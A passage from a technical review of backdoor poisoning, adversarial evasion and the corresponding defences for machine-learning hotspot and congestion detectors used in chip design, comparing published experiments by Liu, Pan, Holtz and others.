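For comparison, networks trained without any poison missed 18% (9 layers) and 10% (13 layers) of the same test hotspots. At 50 variants per clip, both defended networks already missed fewer. They also correctly classified 92% and 97% of the harmless clips containing the trigger, so they had not simply learned to treat the trigger as a sign of a hotspot.

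### What the augmentation costs

Preparing one variant took 0.894 seconds on one processor thread. The 22,194 clips at 500 variants each make 11.1 million variants, so the whole job takes

22,194 × 500 × 0.894 s ≈ 9.9 million s ≈ 115 days.

With 50 variants per clip, it takes 11 to 12 days. The work is easy to run in parallel, so 32 threads would finish in about 3.6 days at 500 variants or under 9 hours at 50. The last 450 variants per clip take up nine tenths of the computing time and reduce attack success by only a few percentage points, so a company would probably stop near 50.

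The detector is meant to avoid simulation, but even 50 variants per clip means preparing 1.1 million variants. The extra data also make the detector more accurate on ordinary clips, which recovers some of that time. The 13-layer network wrongly flagged 19% of harmless clips before augmentation and 6% with 50 variants per clip, saving 13 simulations for every 100 harmless clips screened. If simulating a clip in use takes as long as preparing a variant, the time saved matches the time spent on augmentation after about 8.5 million harmless clips. The 9-layer network improved by only four points and would need more than three times as many.

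Liu and colleagues call this a one-time cost that a company can spread over the detector's life. That holds only while the detector's training data stay the same. Every new batch of layouts from the same designers could contain new poison, and a new manufacturing process changes which patterns print badly. A company that retrains for each process has to repeat the augmentation each time.

### How strong the result is

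The test set contained only 106 hotspots with the trigger, so the final 3% and 1% correspond to three clips and one clip. The 95% confidence interval for three misses in 106 is about 0.6% to 8%. Each figure also comes from a single, partly random training run, which probably explains why attack success on the 9-layer network rose from 8% to 11% between 50 and 100 variants. The fall from above 80% is too large to be explained by such noise, but the results don't establish exactly how many variants a company needs. Liu and colleagues warn that the numbers may not carry over to other settings.

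It is less certain that the defence works for the proposed reason. At 500 variants per clip, the 2,194 poisoned clips yielded 1.1 million variants, of which only 1,285 (about 0.12%) were legal hotspots, compared with 0.38% for clean non-hotspots. The rate may be lower because the trigger fits only into clips with some free space, which may print more reliably. The 1,285 new hotspots still make up 37% of all clips with the insider's trigger added, enough to make the trigger an unreliable shortcut. But 50 variants per clip would produce only about 130 new hotspots, or 6%, and 3 variants about eight. Eight clips seem too few to explain why attack success on the 13-layer network fell from 84% to 38%.

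Augmentation also reduces the poison's share of the training set and greatly increases the number of hotspots. At 500 variants per clip, the training set grows to about 522,000 clips and the original poison falls to 0.4% of it, close to the level at which the attack was only beginning to work in the earlier study. At 50 variants, the share is still about 3%, which was enough for almost complete success in the earlier study, where the training set also contained plenty of hotspots. The new hotspots with the trigger therefore probably do matter. Training once more with all the variants except those hotspots would settle the question, but Liu and colleagues did not report such a control.

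### Triggers that might survive

The experiment used one trigger shape at one fixed position, and the insider did not know about the defence. An insider who did know would look for clips whose variants do not become hotspots. Such clips appear to be common: the 2,194 poisoned clips yielded 1,285 hotspot variants in total, so at least 909 clips yielded none, even after 500 attempts each. An insider could run the same procedure in advance, which would take about 11 days on a single thread, and submit only such clips. The 909 clips would equal 4.5% of the clean data, and the defence would produce few or no hotspots containing the trigger.

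The added clips would still dilute the poison, to about 1.3% of the training set at 50 variants. In the attack study, the trigger began to work at a lower percentage than this and nearly always worked at a higher one. Nobody seems to have tried this attack, so its success rate is unknown, but it requires no more skill than the insider needs for the original attack.

A trigger might also be an exact dimension, such as an unusual gap between two wires. Moving the edges by a few nanometres would erase it from many variants, including those that become hotspots, so the network would not learn from those variants to ignore it. But such a trigger may be hard to plant, because these detectors receive a compressed image that loses fine detail. An attacker could instead use a shape that helps its neighbours print, which would keep the poisoned clips from becoming hotspots. However, adding that shape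 to a real hotspot might repair the defect, which would partly defeat the purpose of the attack.

The insider could also use several triggers at once, or vary a trigger's size and position. Liu and colleagues showed that two triggers can share a network but left changes of size and position to future work. *Bias Busters* did not test the augmentation against either tactic. No other group appears to have published a retest of the defence, so the evidence for it is still limited to one dataset at 45 nm and one trigger.

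### Keeping each team's data separate

A less demanding defence is possible if the company records who drew each clip. Liu and colleagues divided their training data among three imaginary design teams, one of which had a malicious member. They trained a separate detector on each team's clips and took a majority vote of the three. The attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to between 7% and 15%, depending on the network and the trigger, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary clips.

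The remaining failures occur because the poisoned detector almost always votes "non-hotspot", so the vote catches a hotspot only if both clean detectors flag it. If each misses 5% of hotspots independently, at least one of them will miss 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%, which is close to what the experiment found. If two of the three teams have a malicious member using the same trigger, the poisoned detectors have a majority and the attack should succeed almost every time. The same happens if the company mixes all the clips before dividing them. Training takes about as long as for a single detector and needs no extra simulation, but in use every clip has to pass through three detectors.

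### Poisoning in shared training

A single company often has too few layouts to train a good model and will not show its designs to others. Federated learning is a way around this. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the new weights to a central server, which averages them and sends the result back for another round:

w = Σ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ are the weights from participant k, which holds nₖ of the n training examples. *Lithography Hotspot Detection via Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Local Adaptation* (2021) applied the idea to hotspot detectors, sharing one part of the model and fitting another to each participant's own layouts. Open-Source EDA Birds of Feather's *DAC2024 BoF FedEDA* (2024) describes a version for early design predictions that gives smaller designs less influence on the average. The test used 20 designs split among two to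 five participants.

Shared training makes the insider's attack easier. Every participant receives the current model in each round, which gives it white-box access. The server cannot simulate variants of layouts it never sees, so each participant would have to run the cross-class augmentation on its own clips, and a malicious one would skip it. However much the honest participants augmented their clips, they would not produce hotspots containing the attacker's trigger unless the same arrangement happened to occur in their own layouts. Weighting by design size adds the risk that a participant will exaggerate the size of its designs to gain influence.

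Research on federated EDA has focused more on privacy leaks than on poisoning. In *AnalogFed*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a shared model that proposes analog circuits. Their threat model includes a server that tries to reconstruct private circuits from the updates it receives and a participant who tries to find out whether a given circuit was in the training data, but not a participant who submits poisoned updates. One of their protections might make poisoning harder to detect. For roughly the first 600 rounds, participants encrypt their updates so that the server can add them up without reading them, which means it cannot easily check each update for signs of an attack.

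The closest measured case comes from counterfeit-chip detection, a neighbouring field. *FedEDAuth* (2026) reports that an attacker with access to only 4.46% of the training data could degrade a shared detector without being noticed. The attack worked against plain averaging and against FedTrim and Krum, two rules meant to resist bad updates. The paper proposes checking participants before they join. The server compares a trusted reference dataset with a summary of how the model represents each participant's data, searching for outliers, shifted averages and small suspicious clusters. In tests with 50 participants, *FedEDAuth* identified every poisoned one.

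This method may not transfer well to chip design. It requires a trusted dataset, which the insider scenario rules out, and it treats unusual data as suspicious. A memory-chip company's layouts will differ greatly from a processor company's even when both are honest. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, confirmed experimentally that existing defences often have limited effect when participants' data differ strongly or when many participants are malicious. *FedDLAD*, another federated defence, starts from the observation that filters of this kind admit some attackers to the trusted group and exclude some honest participants. In a group of five chip companies, wrongly excluding one could remove a fifth of the model's data, and perhaps its only examples of a particular kind of circuit.

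## Retraining hotspot detectors on adversarial layouts

A dishonest block seller can fool a hotspot detector trained on clean data by changing the layouts after training has finished. In adversarial training, the defender attacks the detector, then trains it on the attacked clips with their correct labels. Liu and colleagues tried this on the smaller of the two networks they had evaded by adding SRAFs. Two rounds cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 37.2%.

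### Training on the worst legal change

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the average loss low even after an attacker has changed each example as harmfully as possible. Aleksander Madry and colleagues put the idea in this form in 2017:

min over θ of  E [ max over x′ in S(x) of  L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

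θ stands for the model's weights and f_θ for the model with those weights. Each training example is an input x with its correct label y, and E is the average over all examples. S(x) is the set of inputs that the attacker can make from x, and x′ is one of them. L is the loss, which is high when the model's output is far from y. The attacker solves the inner maximum with the weights held fixed, and the defender solves the outer minimum.

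Suppose a detector estimates a probability P of 0.9 that a clip contains a hotspot, and the clip does contain one. The usual logarithmic loss, −ln P, is then 0.11. If added SRAFs lower P to 0.4, the loss rises to 0.92, so training on the altered clip changes the weights much more. Training on it also favours features that still indicate the defect when the extra SRAFs are present.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, because that would mean trying every permitted change to every example after each update of the weights. In practice, the training program runs an attack such as projected gradient descent on each small batch of examples, then updates the weights using the results.

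The formula uses the same label y for x and x′, which is correct only if no change in S(x) alters the correct answer. That is a safe assumption for faint noise on a photograph but not for layouts, because an SRAF added to hide a hotspot sometimes fixes the hotspot.

### Simulating the attacked clips

Liu and colleagues therefore put a lithography simulation between the attack and the training:

1. Run the white-box SRAF attack on every training hotspot that the current detector flags.
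2. Simulate the clips that the detector no longer flags.
3. Label those that still print badly as hotspots and add them to the training set.
4. Retrain the detector on the enlarged set.
5. Repeat the process on the retrained detector.

In the first round, network A correctly flagged 2,070 of the 2,774 hotspots in its training set. If the attack hid 99.7% of these from the network, as it did with test clips, it hid about 2,064. Simulation confirmed that 1,725 were still hotspots, so about 340 would now print well. Without the simulation, roughly one in six of the added clips would have been falsely labeled as hotspots, and the detector would have learned to flag some sound layouts.

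The simulation takes a small part of the total time. *Bias Busters* gives a preparation time of 0.9 seconds per clip, so 2,064 clips take about half an hour. The attack averaged 8.6 seconds per clip, or about five hours for the first round. The second round started from 3,910 hotspots at about 18 seconds each, or about 20 hours. Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on one desktop computer with a single graphics card. They chose the white-box attack for its speed, although the black-box search finds at least as many successful changes. At 350 seconds per clip, the black-box search would have taken more than eight days for the first round.

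This procedure roughly approximates the min-max objective. It attacks the network once per round, so the added clips exploit weights that retraining then changes. The attack also stops as soon as the hotspot probability falls to 0.5, so it finds a change that barely succeeds rather than the worst one available. A detector could learn to classify these clips correctly by a narrow margin and still fail when the attacker adds another bar or two.

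### Results of two rounds

The first round brought the number of training hotspots to 4,499. The retrained network flagged 3,910 of them, and attacking those produced another 2,141 confirmed hotspots. After both rounds, 58% of the hotspots in the training set came from attacks. Liu and colleagues tested each version of the network on hotspots it had not trained on and had correctly flagged before the attack.

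| | Original network A | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed hotspots added to training | none | 1,725 | 2,141 |
| Attacked test clips that the detector no longer flags | 99.7% | 73.6% | 37.2% |
| Overall accuracy without an attack | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Hotspot accuracy without an attack | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Average attack time per layout | 8.6 s | 18.2 s | 22.9 s |
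| SRAFs inserted per clip (mean) | 5.3 | 7.3 | 7.2 |

The fall is far too large to be chance. If the tests used 500 clips, as the original attack did, the margin of error on the last success rate is about four percentage points. Two other changes to the network helped much less. The undefended 15-layer network B still failed on 85.5% of attacked clips. Liu and colleagues also trained a copy of network A on 160 wave components of the image instead of 32, to test whether more detailed input would help, but the attack succeeded on every clip and needed only 2.9 SRAFs on average.

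After retraining, the detector still passes about 74% of harmless clips, although adding thousands of hotspots to the training set might have made it flag everything more readily. This follows from the unchanged figures, because overall accuracy here is the average of the rates for hotspots and non-hotspots. Retraining also doesn't slow the detector down in use.

The unchanged accuracy is somewhat surprising, because adversarial training often makes neural networks less accurate on unaltered inputs (Kuang, 2026). Accuracy may have held because the detector, which was right only 73% of the time, had little to lose, and because the added clips were valid layouts with verified labels. A more accurate detector might lose more accuracy, but Liu and colleagues retrained only this one.

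### What the attacker can still achieve

More than a third of the attacks still succeed. As in the first attack study, some of them succeed only because they accidentally repaired the hotspot, and Liu and colleagues did not report how many of the clips that evaded the retrained networks were still hotspots. If that share was between 77% (measured on the original network B) and 84% (network A), the success rate after two rounds, excluding accidental repairs, is about 29% to 31%.

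Suppose a seller's block contains 1,000 hotspots. The twice-retrained detector misses 280 of them without any attack. The attack hides another 268, of which between 207 and 226 are still defects. In total, the detector misses about 500 real defects, compared with 887 before retraining. More than half of those 500 would be missed even without an attack, so after two rounds a better detector would help the buyer more than further retraining.

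Attacking the 720 hotspots that the detector flags takes about 4.6 hours at 22.9 seconds each, compared with 1.7 hours at the original speed. About three more hours of computing on a desktop is unlikely to deter someone planning to sell a defective block.

Retraining looks more useful if the seller needs to hide every hotspot. Liu and colleagues describe the seller's aim as making the whole design appear free of hotspots. Suppose a block has five hotspots that the detector would normally flag, and that the attack succeeds or fails on each independently. The chance of hiding all five is 0.997⁵, or about 98.5%, against the original network and 0.372⁵, or about 0.7%, against the twice-retrained one. The buyer simulates every flagged clip, so one hotspot that the attack fails to hide is enough to expose a defect. The seller could repair the hotspots that the attack cannot hide, but this would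 reduce the profit from the fraud.

### How narrow the test was

Liu and colleagues recomputed the attack against each retrained network, which is a fairer test than reusing clips that had evaded the original network. But they used the same search, with the same settings, to produce the training clips and to test the retrained networks. Neither the training nor the test included the vertical bars and finer positions that the design rules also allow.

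They did not run the black-box search on the retrained networks, which is an important omission because this search had beaten the white-box attack on network B. If retraining has made the gradients less reliable for finding the best positions, the white-box shortlist will omit more of those positions, and part of the fall to 37.2% will be due to a weaker search. A defender could check this by testing every permitted bar instead of a shortlist, which would take a few minutes per clip.

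Liu and colleagues expect retraining on one attack to give some protection against others, but they do not guarantee it, because another attack may make changes that the first did not. For example, a later attack also removes SRAFs already in the layout. Pan, Chang and colleagues used that attack in *Robustify ML-Based Lithography Hotspot Detectors* (2022) and reported poor results from a single round of adversarial training with 750 attacked layouts.

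Liu and colleagues did not report a third round of retraining. The attack success rate fell by 26 percentage points in the first round and 36 in the second, with no sign of levelling off, but two rounds are too few to predict where it would stop. Each round also takes more computation than the last, because there are more hotspots to attack and each attack takes longer.

Every clip that the defence added was a hotspot with extra SRAFs, so the detector may also have learned to treat attack-style SRAFs as evidence of a hotspot, much as a backdoored detector learns to treat a trigger as evidence of a harmless clip. It would then resist the attack and score normally on ordinary test clips, but it would wrongly flag sound layouts from honest suppliers who place SRAFs in unusual ways. Liu and colleagues discarded the roughly 340 clips that the attack had repaired in the first round. Adding them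 to the training set as non-hotspots would have been useful and taken almost no effort, and similar clips could have tested whether the detector had learned this shortcut.

### Congestion predictors

Holtz and Cheng applied adversarial training to congestion models. Their attacker keeps every gate within its routing tile, so the label stays correct, as the min-max formula assumes, and the defender does not need to rerun the router for each altered placement.

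The attack uses projected gradient descent. Each step proposes a new coordinate uᵢ for every gate, whose original coordinate is xᵢ. The program then finds zᵢ, the closest value to uᵢ that keeps the gate in its tile. Only a limited number of gates may move, so it ranks them by

gainᵢ = (uᵢ − xᵢ)² − (uᵢ − zᵢ)²

A gate's gain is how much closer it gets to its proposed position by moving to zᵢ instead of staying where it was. The program moves the gates with the highest gains and returns the others to their original places. During training, Holtz and Cheng altered half of each batch this way.

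They tested a convolutional network and a graph network on designs from CircuitNet, a public collection of more than 10,000 samples based on open-source processors. They used two forms of the attack, one that makes a design look free of congestion and the other that makes the prediction as wrong as possible. The table gives the structural similarity between the predicted and true congestion maps, where 1 means identical. Earlier work treats a score above 0.8 as one sign of a good predictor.

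| Gates moved | Convolutional, ordinary training | Convolutional, adversarial training | Graph, ordinary training | Graph, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 0.797 | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| 1%, at random | 0.797 | 0.712 | 0.797 | 0.693 |
| 1%, to hide congestion | 0.626 | 0.683 | 0.613 | 0.764 |
| 5%, to hide congestion | 0.515 | 0.618 | 0.503 | 0.739 |
| 1%, to maximise error | 0.453 | 0.701 | 0.446 | 0.694 |
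| 5%, to maximise error | 0.433 | 0.719 | 0.422 | 0.695 |

Adversarial training helped against every attack in the table, but none of the scores under attack reached 0.8. It prevented the most dangerous error, in which moving 1% of the gates made a crowded design look almost empty. After adversarial training, the convolutional network predicted an average squared congestion of 0.011 under the same kind of attack, close to the 0.010 it predicted without one. The total was about right, but a similarity of 0.683 means the network still put some of the congestion in the wrong places.

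The ordinary convolutional network lost almost nothing when a random 1% of the gates moved, but the adversarially trained one fell from 0.797 to 0.712. Designers adjust placements constantly, so honest users would probably notice this drop more than the small loss on unaltered designs. For the adversarially trained graph network, random moves did as much damage as moves chosen to maximise error. The attack's gradients may therefore have stopped pointing to the most harmful moves, and a better search might do more damage than the table shows.

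After training, the graph network's clean scores are identical to the convolutional network's on both reported measures. This looks like a copying error, so it is uncertain how training affected the graph network's clean scores. Holtz and Cheng also found that a model recovered most on the measure that its training attack had targeted. Like Liu and colleagues, they tested with the same kind of attack they had used in training.

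### Voltage-drop and mask models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report adversarial training for congestion, voltage-drop or mask-optimisation models, although researchers continue to develop them. One such model, *WACA-UNet* (2025), predicts voltage drop, the voltage lost as current flows through a chip's power wiring. The exact method solves GV = J, where G describes how well the wiring conducts, J the currents the circuit draws, and V the resulting voltages. A legal change to the power wiring alters G and so may alter the correct voltages. A defender could adapt the procedure of Liu and colleagues by solving the equation again for each attacked design and training on the new voltages.

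Mask optimisation is harder to fit into this scheme because the model produces a mask rather than a classification. Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model in *MorphOPC* that turns a target layout into a mask, and evaluated it by how accurately the masks print and how much they cost to make. An attacker would look for legal layouts for which the model produces a bad mask. Lithography simulation could confirm that the mask prints badly, but retraining would also need a good mask for the same layout, which the defender would have to compute with the slow conventional method that the model is meant to replace.

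## Penalising sharp changes in the hotspot detector's loss

Adversarial training needs attacked clips, which take hours to produce, and it may not help against attacks unlike those in the training set. Curvature regularisation works without attacked clips by adding a penalty to the training loss that grows when the loss curves sharply around a training example, so that small changes to a layout have small, steady effects on the detector's output. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) proposed the method for photographs. Pan and colleagues adapted it to hotspot detectors by measuring the curvature only where an attacker could legally add or remove SRAFs. In their tests, this cut the attack success rate from 40.8% to 18.8%.

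### Why a curved loss is easier to attack

In the earlier example, the detector gives a real hotspot a probability of 0.9, so the loss is 0.11. The detector stops flagging the clip when the probability falls below 0.5, where the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The attacker therefore has to raise the loss by c = 0.59. If the loss rises steadily by g = 0.1 per unit of change to the clip, the attacker needs a change of 5.9 units.

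If the slope steepens along the way, a smaller change is enough. Let ν be the curvature, the rate at which the slope increases. After a change of r units the loss has risen by gr + ½νr², which reaches c when

r = (g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With the numbers above, a curvature of 0.1 reduces the required change to 2.6 units, and a curvature of 1 reduces it to 1.0. All three detectors have the same loss and slope at the original clip, and differ only in how the loss curves near it.

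A real clip has millions of pixels and so millions of directions in which it can change. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives, Hᵢⱼ = ∂²ℓ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, where ℓ is the loss and xᵢ the value of pixel i. Each entry gives the effect of changing one pixel on the slope for another. For a small change r to the whole image,

ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x)ᵀr + ½ rᵀHr

The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. In the earlier formula for r, ν is now the largest eigenvalue and g is the length of the gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that if the approximation is exact, no change shorter than r can flip the answer. The approximation is good only close to the clip, so the result explains why curvature matters but guarantees nothing about a real network.

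The method does not address how steep the loss is. According to the formula, the required change is c/g when there is no curvature, so a straight but steep loss is still easy to attack.

The idea came from adversarial training. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained an image classifier further on attacked photographs, the large eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian shrank, meaning the loss became less curved. The original classifier was right on 38.0% of photographs after a one-step attack and 0.2% after a 20-step attack. After the extra training, it was right on 61.0% and 56.9%. The additional attack steps then made little difference because, when the loss is nearly linear, the first gradient already points in the right direction. It was still unclear whether the lower curvature caused the robustness, so the researchers trained another network directly for low curvature.

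### The penalty and its cost

One way to discourage large eigenvalues of either sign is to penalise the sum of their squares. That sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random directions z, but nobody can write out H for a layout image. At 2,048 by 2,048 pixels it would have more than 17 trillion entries. The product Hz is much cheaper to estimate from the gradient at two nearby points:

Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h

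If the gradient is the same at both points, the loss is straight between them. The step length h should not be too small, because many networks consist of straight pieces joined at corners. A tiny step would show almost no curvature even where the loss bends sharply slightly further away.

Only a few eigenvalues are large in practice, so averaging over random directions would waste most of the computation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one direction per image instead, z = sign(∇ℓ)/‖sign(∇ℓ)‖, because the gradient tends to point where the loss curves most. The training objective becomes

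ℓ(x) + γ · ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

The weight γ, which absorbs the factor 1/h², sets how much accuracy on the training examples the defender will give up for a flatter loss. The penalty takes two gradient calculations per example, compared with around ten for adversarial training against a strong attack.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, an ordinary network classified 94.9% of unaltered images correctly, but none after a 20-step attack. The penalised network scored 81.2% on unaltered images and 36.3% under attack, compared with 79.4% and 43.7% for an adversarially trained network. Flatness therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the benefit of adversarial training on images. In this test, the penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered images by nearly 14 points.

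A defence can look robust against gradient-based attacks merely because it makes gradients uninformative. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked for this on a larger penalised network that had scored 41.4% under attack. A gradient-free search did less damage than the gradient attack, which is reassuring. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports that stronger gradient attacks, in *AutoAttack*-style tests two years later, lowered the score to 38.5%.

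### Measuring curvature where SRAFs can go

The sign of the gradient suits an attacker who can make every pixel slightly lighter or darker. On a layout, most of those changes are illegal. Pan and colleagues therefore replaced z with a direction derived from the design rules:

z′ = (mᵢ − mᵣ) / ‖mᵢ − mᵣ‖

Here mᵢ is an image with a 1 wherever a new SRAF could legally go and a 0 elsewhere, and mᵣ has a 1 on every existing SRAF, which an attacker could remove. A step along z′ adds a faint trace of metal in all the legal gaps and fades all the existing SRAFs, while the vias stay as they are. The penalty keeps its form:

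L = ‖∇ℓ(x + hz′) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

The rules resemble those of Liu and colleagues, but bars may also be vertical, and their positions and lengths can vary in steps of 1 nm. To compute mᵢ quickly, Pan and colleagues measured spacing by the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances instead of the straight-line distance. This excludes some legal positions near corners. A point 35 nm across and 35 nm up from an SRAF is 49 nm away in a straight line, more than the required 40 nm, but the approximation counts it as 35 nm and so excludes it. They also left out positions far from any via.

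The direction z′, unlike z, depends only on the layout, so a company can compute it once per clip. The training set contains no altered clips, so none have to be simulated. The finished detector runs as fast as one trained without the penalty.

However, the penalty tests a much smaller and more diffuse change than a real attack makes. Pan and colleagues used a step with h = 1, which changes each pixel in the legal regions by about a thousandth if those regions cover a quarter of the image. An attacker changes a few thousand pixels from 0 to 1, and adding one full-length bar moves the image about 61 times as far as the step does. The loss could therefore be straight over the step and still bend sharply before the bar is complete.

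A penalty along a single direction can also miss curvature entirely. Suppose part of the loss is ½k(a − b)², where a and b are the amounts of metal at two legal positions that are both empty. A step along z′ raises a and b equally, so a − b stays at zero, the gradient of this part does not change, and it adds nothing to the penalty. An attacker who fills only one position moves in a direction where this part has curvature k. Whether such cancellations are common in trained detectors is unknown, so the argument for the rule-guided direction depends on the experiments.

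### The group gradient attack

Pan and colleagues tested their detectors with an attack from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking a CNN-based Layout Hotspot Detector Using Group Gradient Method*. It begins by listing possible changes. Every existing SRAF is a candidate for removal, and a scan of the clip finds places where a new bar of random legal size would pass DRC. This gives around 100 candidates. Each receives a weight αᵢ between 0 (leave it out) and 1 (make the change in full), and the attack looks for weights that minimise

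Σ αᵢ² + λ · f(X + Σ αᵢXᵢ)

X is the original layout, and Xᵢ is an image of candidate i, negated if the candidate is a removal. The function f is positive when the detector classifies the clip as a hotspot and negative when it does not. The first term limits the number of changes, and the second, weighted by λ, pushes the detector towards "non-hotspot".

Partly drawn bars cannot be manufactured, so once the blended layout evades the detector, the attack returns to the original clip and makes the changes in full, starting with the one with the largest weight. It stops when the detector no longer flags the clip or it reaches a limit on the number of changes. If it reaches the limit first, it adjusts the weights and tries again, for up to six steps.

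The slope of f with respect to αᵢ is the sum of the pixel gradients under bar i, the same quantity that Liu and colleagues used to shortlist bars, so both methods rank additions the same way at the first step. The group method then adjusts all the weights together and recomputes the gradient on the blended layout, so it can partly account for how changes interact.

Yang and colleagues attacked 1,600 hotspot clips. Their detector found 83.9% of them before the attack, 61.8% with at most one change per clip, 51.3% with at most two, and 45.8% with at most three. It still found 56.1% after three changes by the pixel-gradient method they used for comparison. They describe that method as inserting bars in order of their gradient sums, but in the original attack, Liu and colleagues also ran the detector on each of the 180 best candidates before choosing one. If Yang and colleagues implemented the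 method as they described it, they compared their attack with a weaker version of the original.

Yang and colleagues require altered clips to remain hotspots, but neither they nor Pan and colleagues report simulations to confirm that the clips did. Some of the successful attacks in both studies may therefore have accidentally repaired the hotspot, as in the first SRAF attack. Removing SRAFs should cause fewer accidental repairs, since SRAFs help their neighbours print.

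### The comparison of four detectors

Pan and colleagues trained four versions of a small convolutional detector on 68,565 via clips, including 5,012 hotspots. One had no defence, one used adversarial training, one used the plain curvature penalty with the gradient's sign as its direction, and one used the rule-guided penalty. The attacker knew each detector's weights and could make up to 20 changes per clip. The test used 400 hotspots in four groups of 100, and all figures are averages over the groups. The attack success rate counts only hotspots that the detector had found before the attack.

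| | No defence | Adversarial training | Plain curvature penalty | Rule-guided penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotspots found before the attack | 74.3% | 69.0% | 82.0% | 85.0% |
| Hotspots found after the attack | 43.8% | 59.5% | 63.0% | 69.0% |
| Success rate implied by these two rows | 41% | 14% | 23% | 19% |
| Success rate reported | 40.8% | 44.0% | 23.1% | 18.8% |

The adversarial-training column is inconsistent. If a detector finds 69.0% of hotspots before an attack and 59.5% afterwards, it has lost

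(69.0 − 59.5) / 69.0 = 13.8%

of those it had found, not 44.0%. The same calculation reproduces the reported success rate for the other three detectors, and it does so in every one of the four groups as well as on average.

The 59.5% is more likely to be the mistake. Each group had 100 hotspots, and before the attack the adversarially trained detector found 69, 66, 75 and 66 of them. The reported attack success rates exactly match 26, 28, 32 and 35 successful attacks on those hotspots. The detector should then have found 43, 38, 43 and 31 after the attack, an average of 38.8%, but the paper lists 60, 60, 57 and 61. The paper's text also says adversarial training loses more accuracy than no defence, which fits the 44.0%. But this evidence is indirect, and the figures after the attack could be correct.

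The paper links to its code and dataset, and rerunning the adversarially trained detector would settle the matter. No corrected table appears to have been published. Pan's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Intelligent Electronic Design Automation through Machine Learning Methods*, still presents the rule-guided penalty as a robust defence.

If the success rates are right, adversarial training was slightly worse than no defence. If the accuracies are right, it had the lowest attack success rate of the four, and the claim that it failed is wrong. In either case, the rule-guided detector found the most hotspots under attack, partly because it found more before the attack.

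### How much the penalty helped

The benefit over no defence is too large to be chance. The attack hid 122 of the 297 hotspots that the undefended detector had found, but only 64 of the 340 that the rule-guided detector had found. In a block with 1,000 hotspots, the undefended detector would miss about 562 under attack and the rule-guided detector about 310. The rule-guided detector would therefore find 252 more, about 107 because it detects more hotspots before the attack and about 145 because fewer attacks succeed.

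The advantage of the rule-guided direction over the plain penalty is less certain. The attack hid 76 of 328 hotspots from the plain version, and the gap between the two versions could easily arise by chance with so few clips. The plain penalty did marginally better in one of the four groups. It also used h = 6 and a weight of 0.33, while the rule-guided version used h = 1 and a weight of 0.2. Pan and colleagues do not explain how they chose these values, so better tuning might account for some of the gap. Repeating the training several times with the same tuning effort for each version would show whether the design rules themselves help.

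Detection before the attack improved by almost 11 points, which is surprising because the same kind of penalty reduced accuracy so much on photographs. Pan and colleagues suggest that a smoother loss reduces overfitting. But the penalised detectors may also flag more clips of every kind, including harmless ones. This would raise the share of hotspots found and make hotspots harder to hide, because each would start further above the threshold. Pan and colleagues do not report how many harmless clips each detector flagged.

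The reported AUC under attack, which does not depend on the threshold, rose from 0.786 without a defence to 0.881 with the rule-guided penalty, so the detector became better at ranking hotspots above harmless clips. However, AUC does not measure how many extra simulations the detector would cause at the threshold in use. A company should measure this before adopting the penalty.

The attack may also have been too weak to find all the weaknesses. Up to 20 changes per clip hid 41% of the hotspots that the undefended detector found, while Yang and colleagues hid about 45% with only three. The detectors and clips differed, but this suggests that the main limit was the search, which used few steps and about 100 candidates. Pan and colleagues did not test a gradient-free attack, such as the black-box search that Liu and colleagues used. That search would be a particularly useful check because the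 penalty acts directly on the gradients that the group method follows.

### Why adversarial training might have failed

Pan and colleagues attribute the failure, if the 44.0% is right, to narrow coverage. Their 750 attacked clips cover only a tiny part of the legal changes, and a white-box attacker can choose new changes to suit the retrained weights. They add that the attacked clips may have taught the detector trivial features at the expense of useful ones, which could explain why it found fewer hotspots even without an attack.

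Liu and colleagues got a much better result from retraining than Pan and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Liu and colleagues added about five times as many attacked clips, over two rounds instead of one. Their attack could remove SRAFs as well as add them, and they used a different, larger dataset. They also simulated the attacked clips before labelling them, while Pan and colleagues describe adding theirs with hotspot labels and do not mention simulating them first.

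Pan and colleagues also retrained from scratch. The attacked clips exploited weaknesses in the old weights, and a newly trained network may have different ones. Liu and colleagues had found that none of the clips that evaded one of their networks evaded another. Clips made to attack the old detector may therefore have done little to improve the new one, and the obvious remedy would be to repeat the attack and retraining.

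None of this shows that curvature regularisation is better than adversarial training done well, and on photographs it was somewhat worse. A fair comparison would give both methods similar computing time and run several rounds of retraining with simulated labels. A defender could combine them, since the penalty changes the training objective and adversarial training changes the data, but Pan and colleagues did not test this.

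### A smaller gain in an earlier test

Xie and colleagues had already tried the plain penalty on a hotspot detector, with less success. It lowered the attack success rate, measured over all attempted attacks, from 17.1% to 14.6%, a relative reduction of about 15%, compared with 43% for the plain penalty in the later study. AUC fell from 0.895 to 0.885. If the test covered all 1,600 hotspot clips in their dataset, the penalty stopped about 40 attacks, which is close to what chance could produce.

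The most obvious difference is the attack, which could only insert SRAFs and had rarely succeeded to begin with. The detector may have barely recognised the hotspots that the attack did hide, and flattening the loss does little to protect a clip that starts near the threshold. Poorly chosen settings may also be a reason, since Xie and colleagues did not publish the step length or weight of their penalty. They concluded that the penalty should be adapted to the shapes of SRAFs, which Pan, Xie and others then did.

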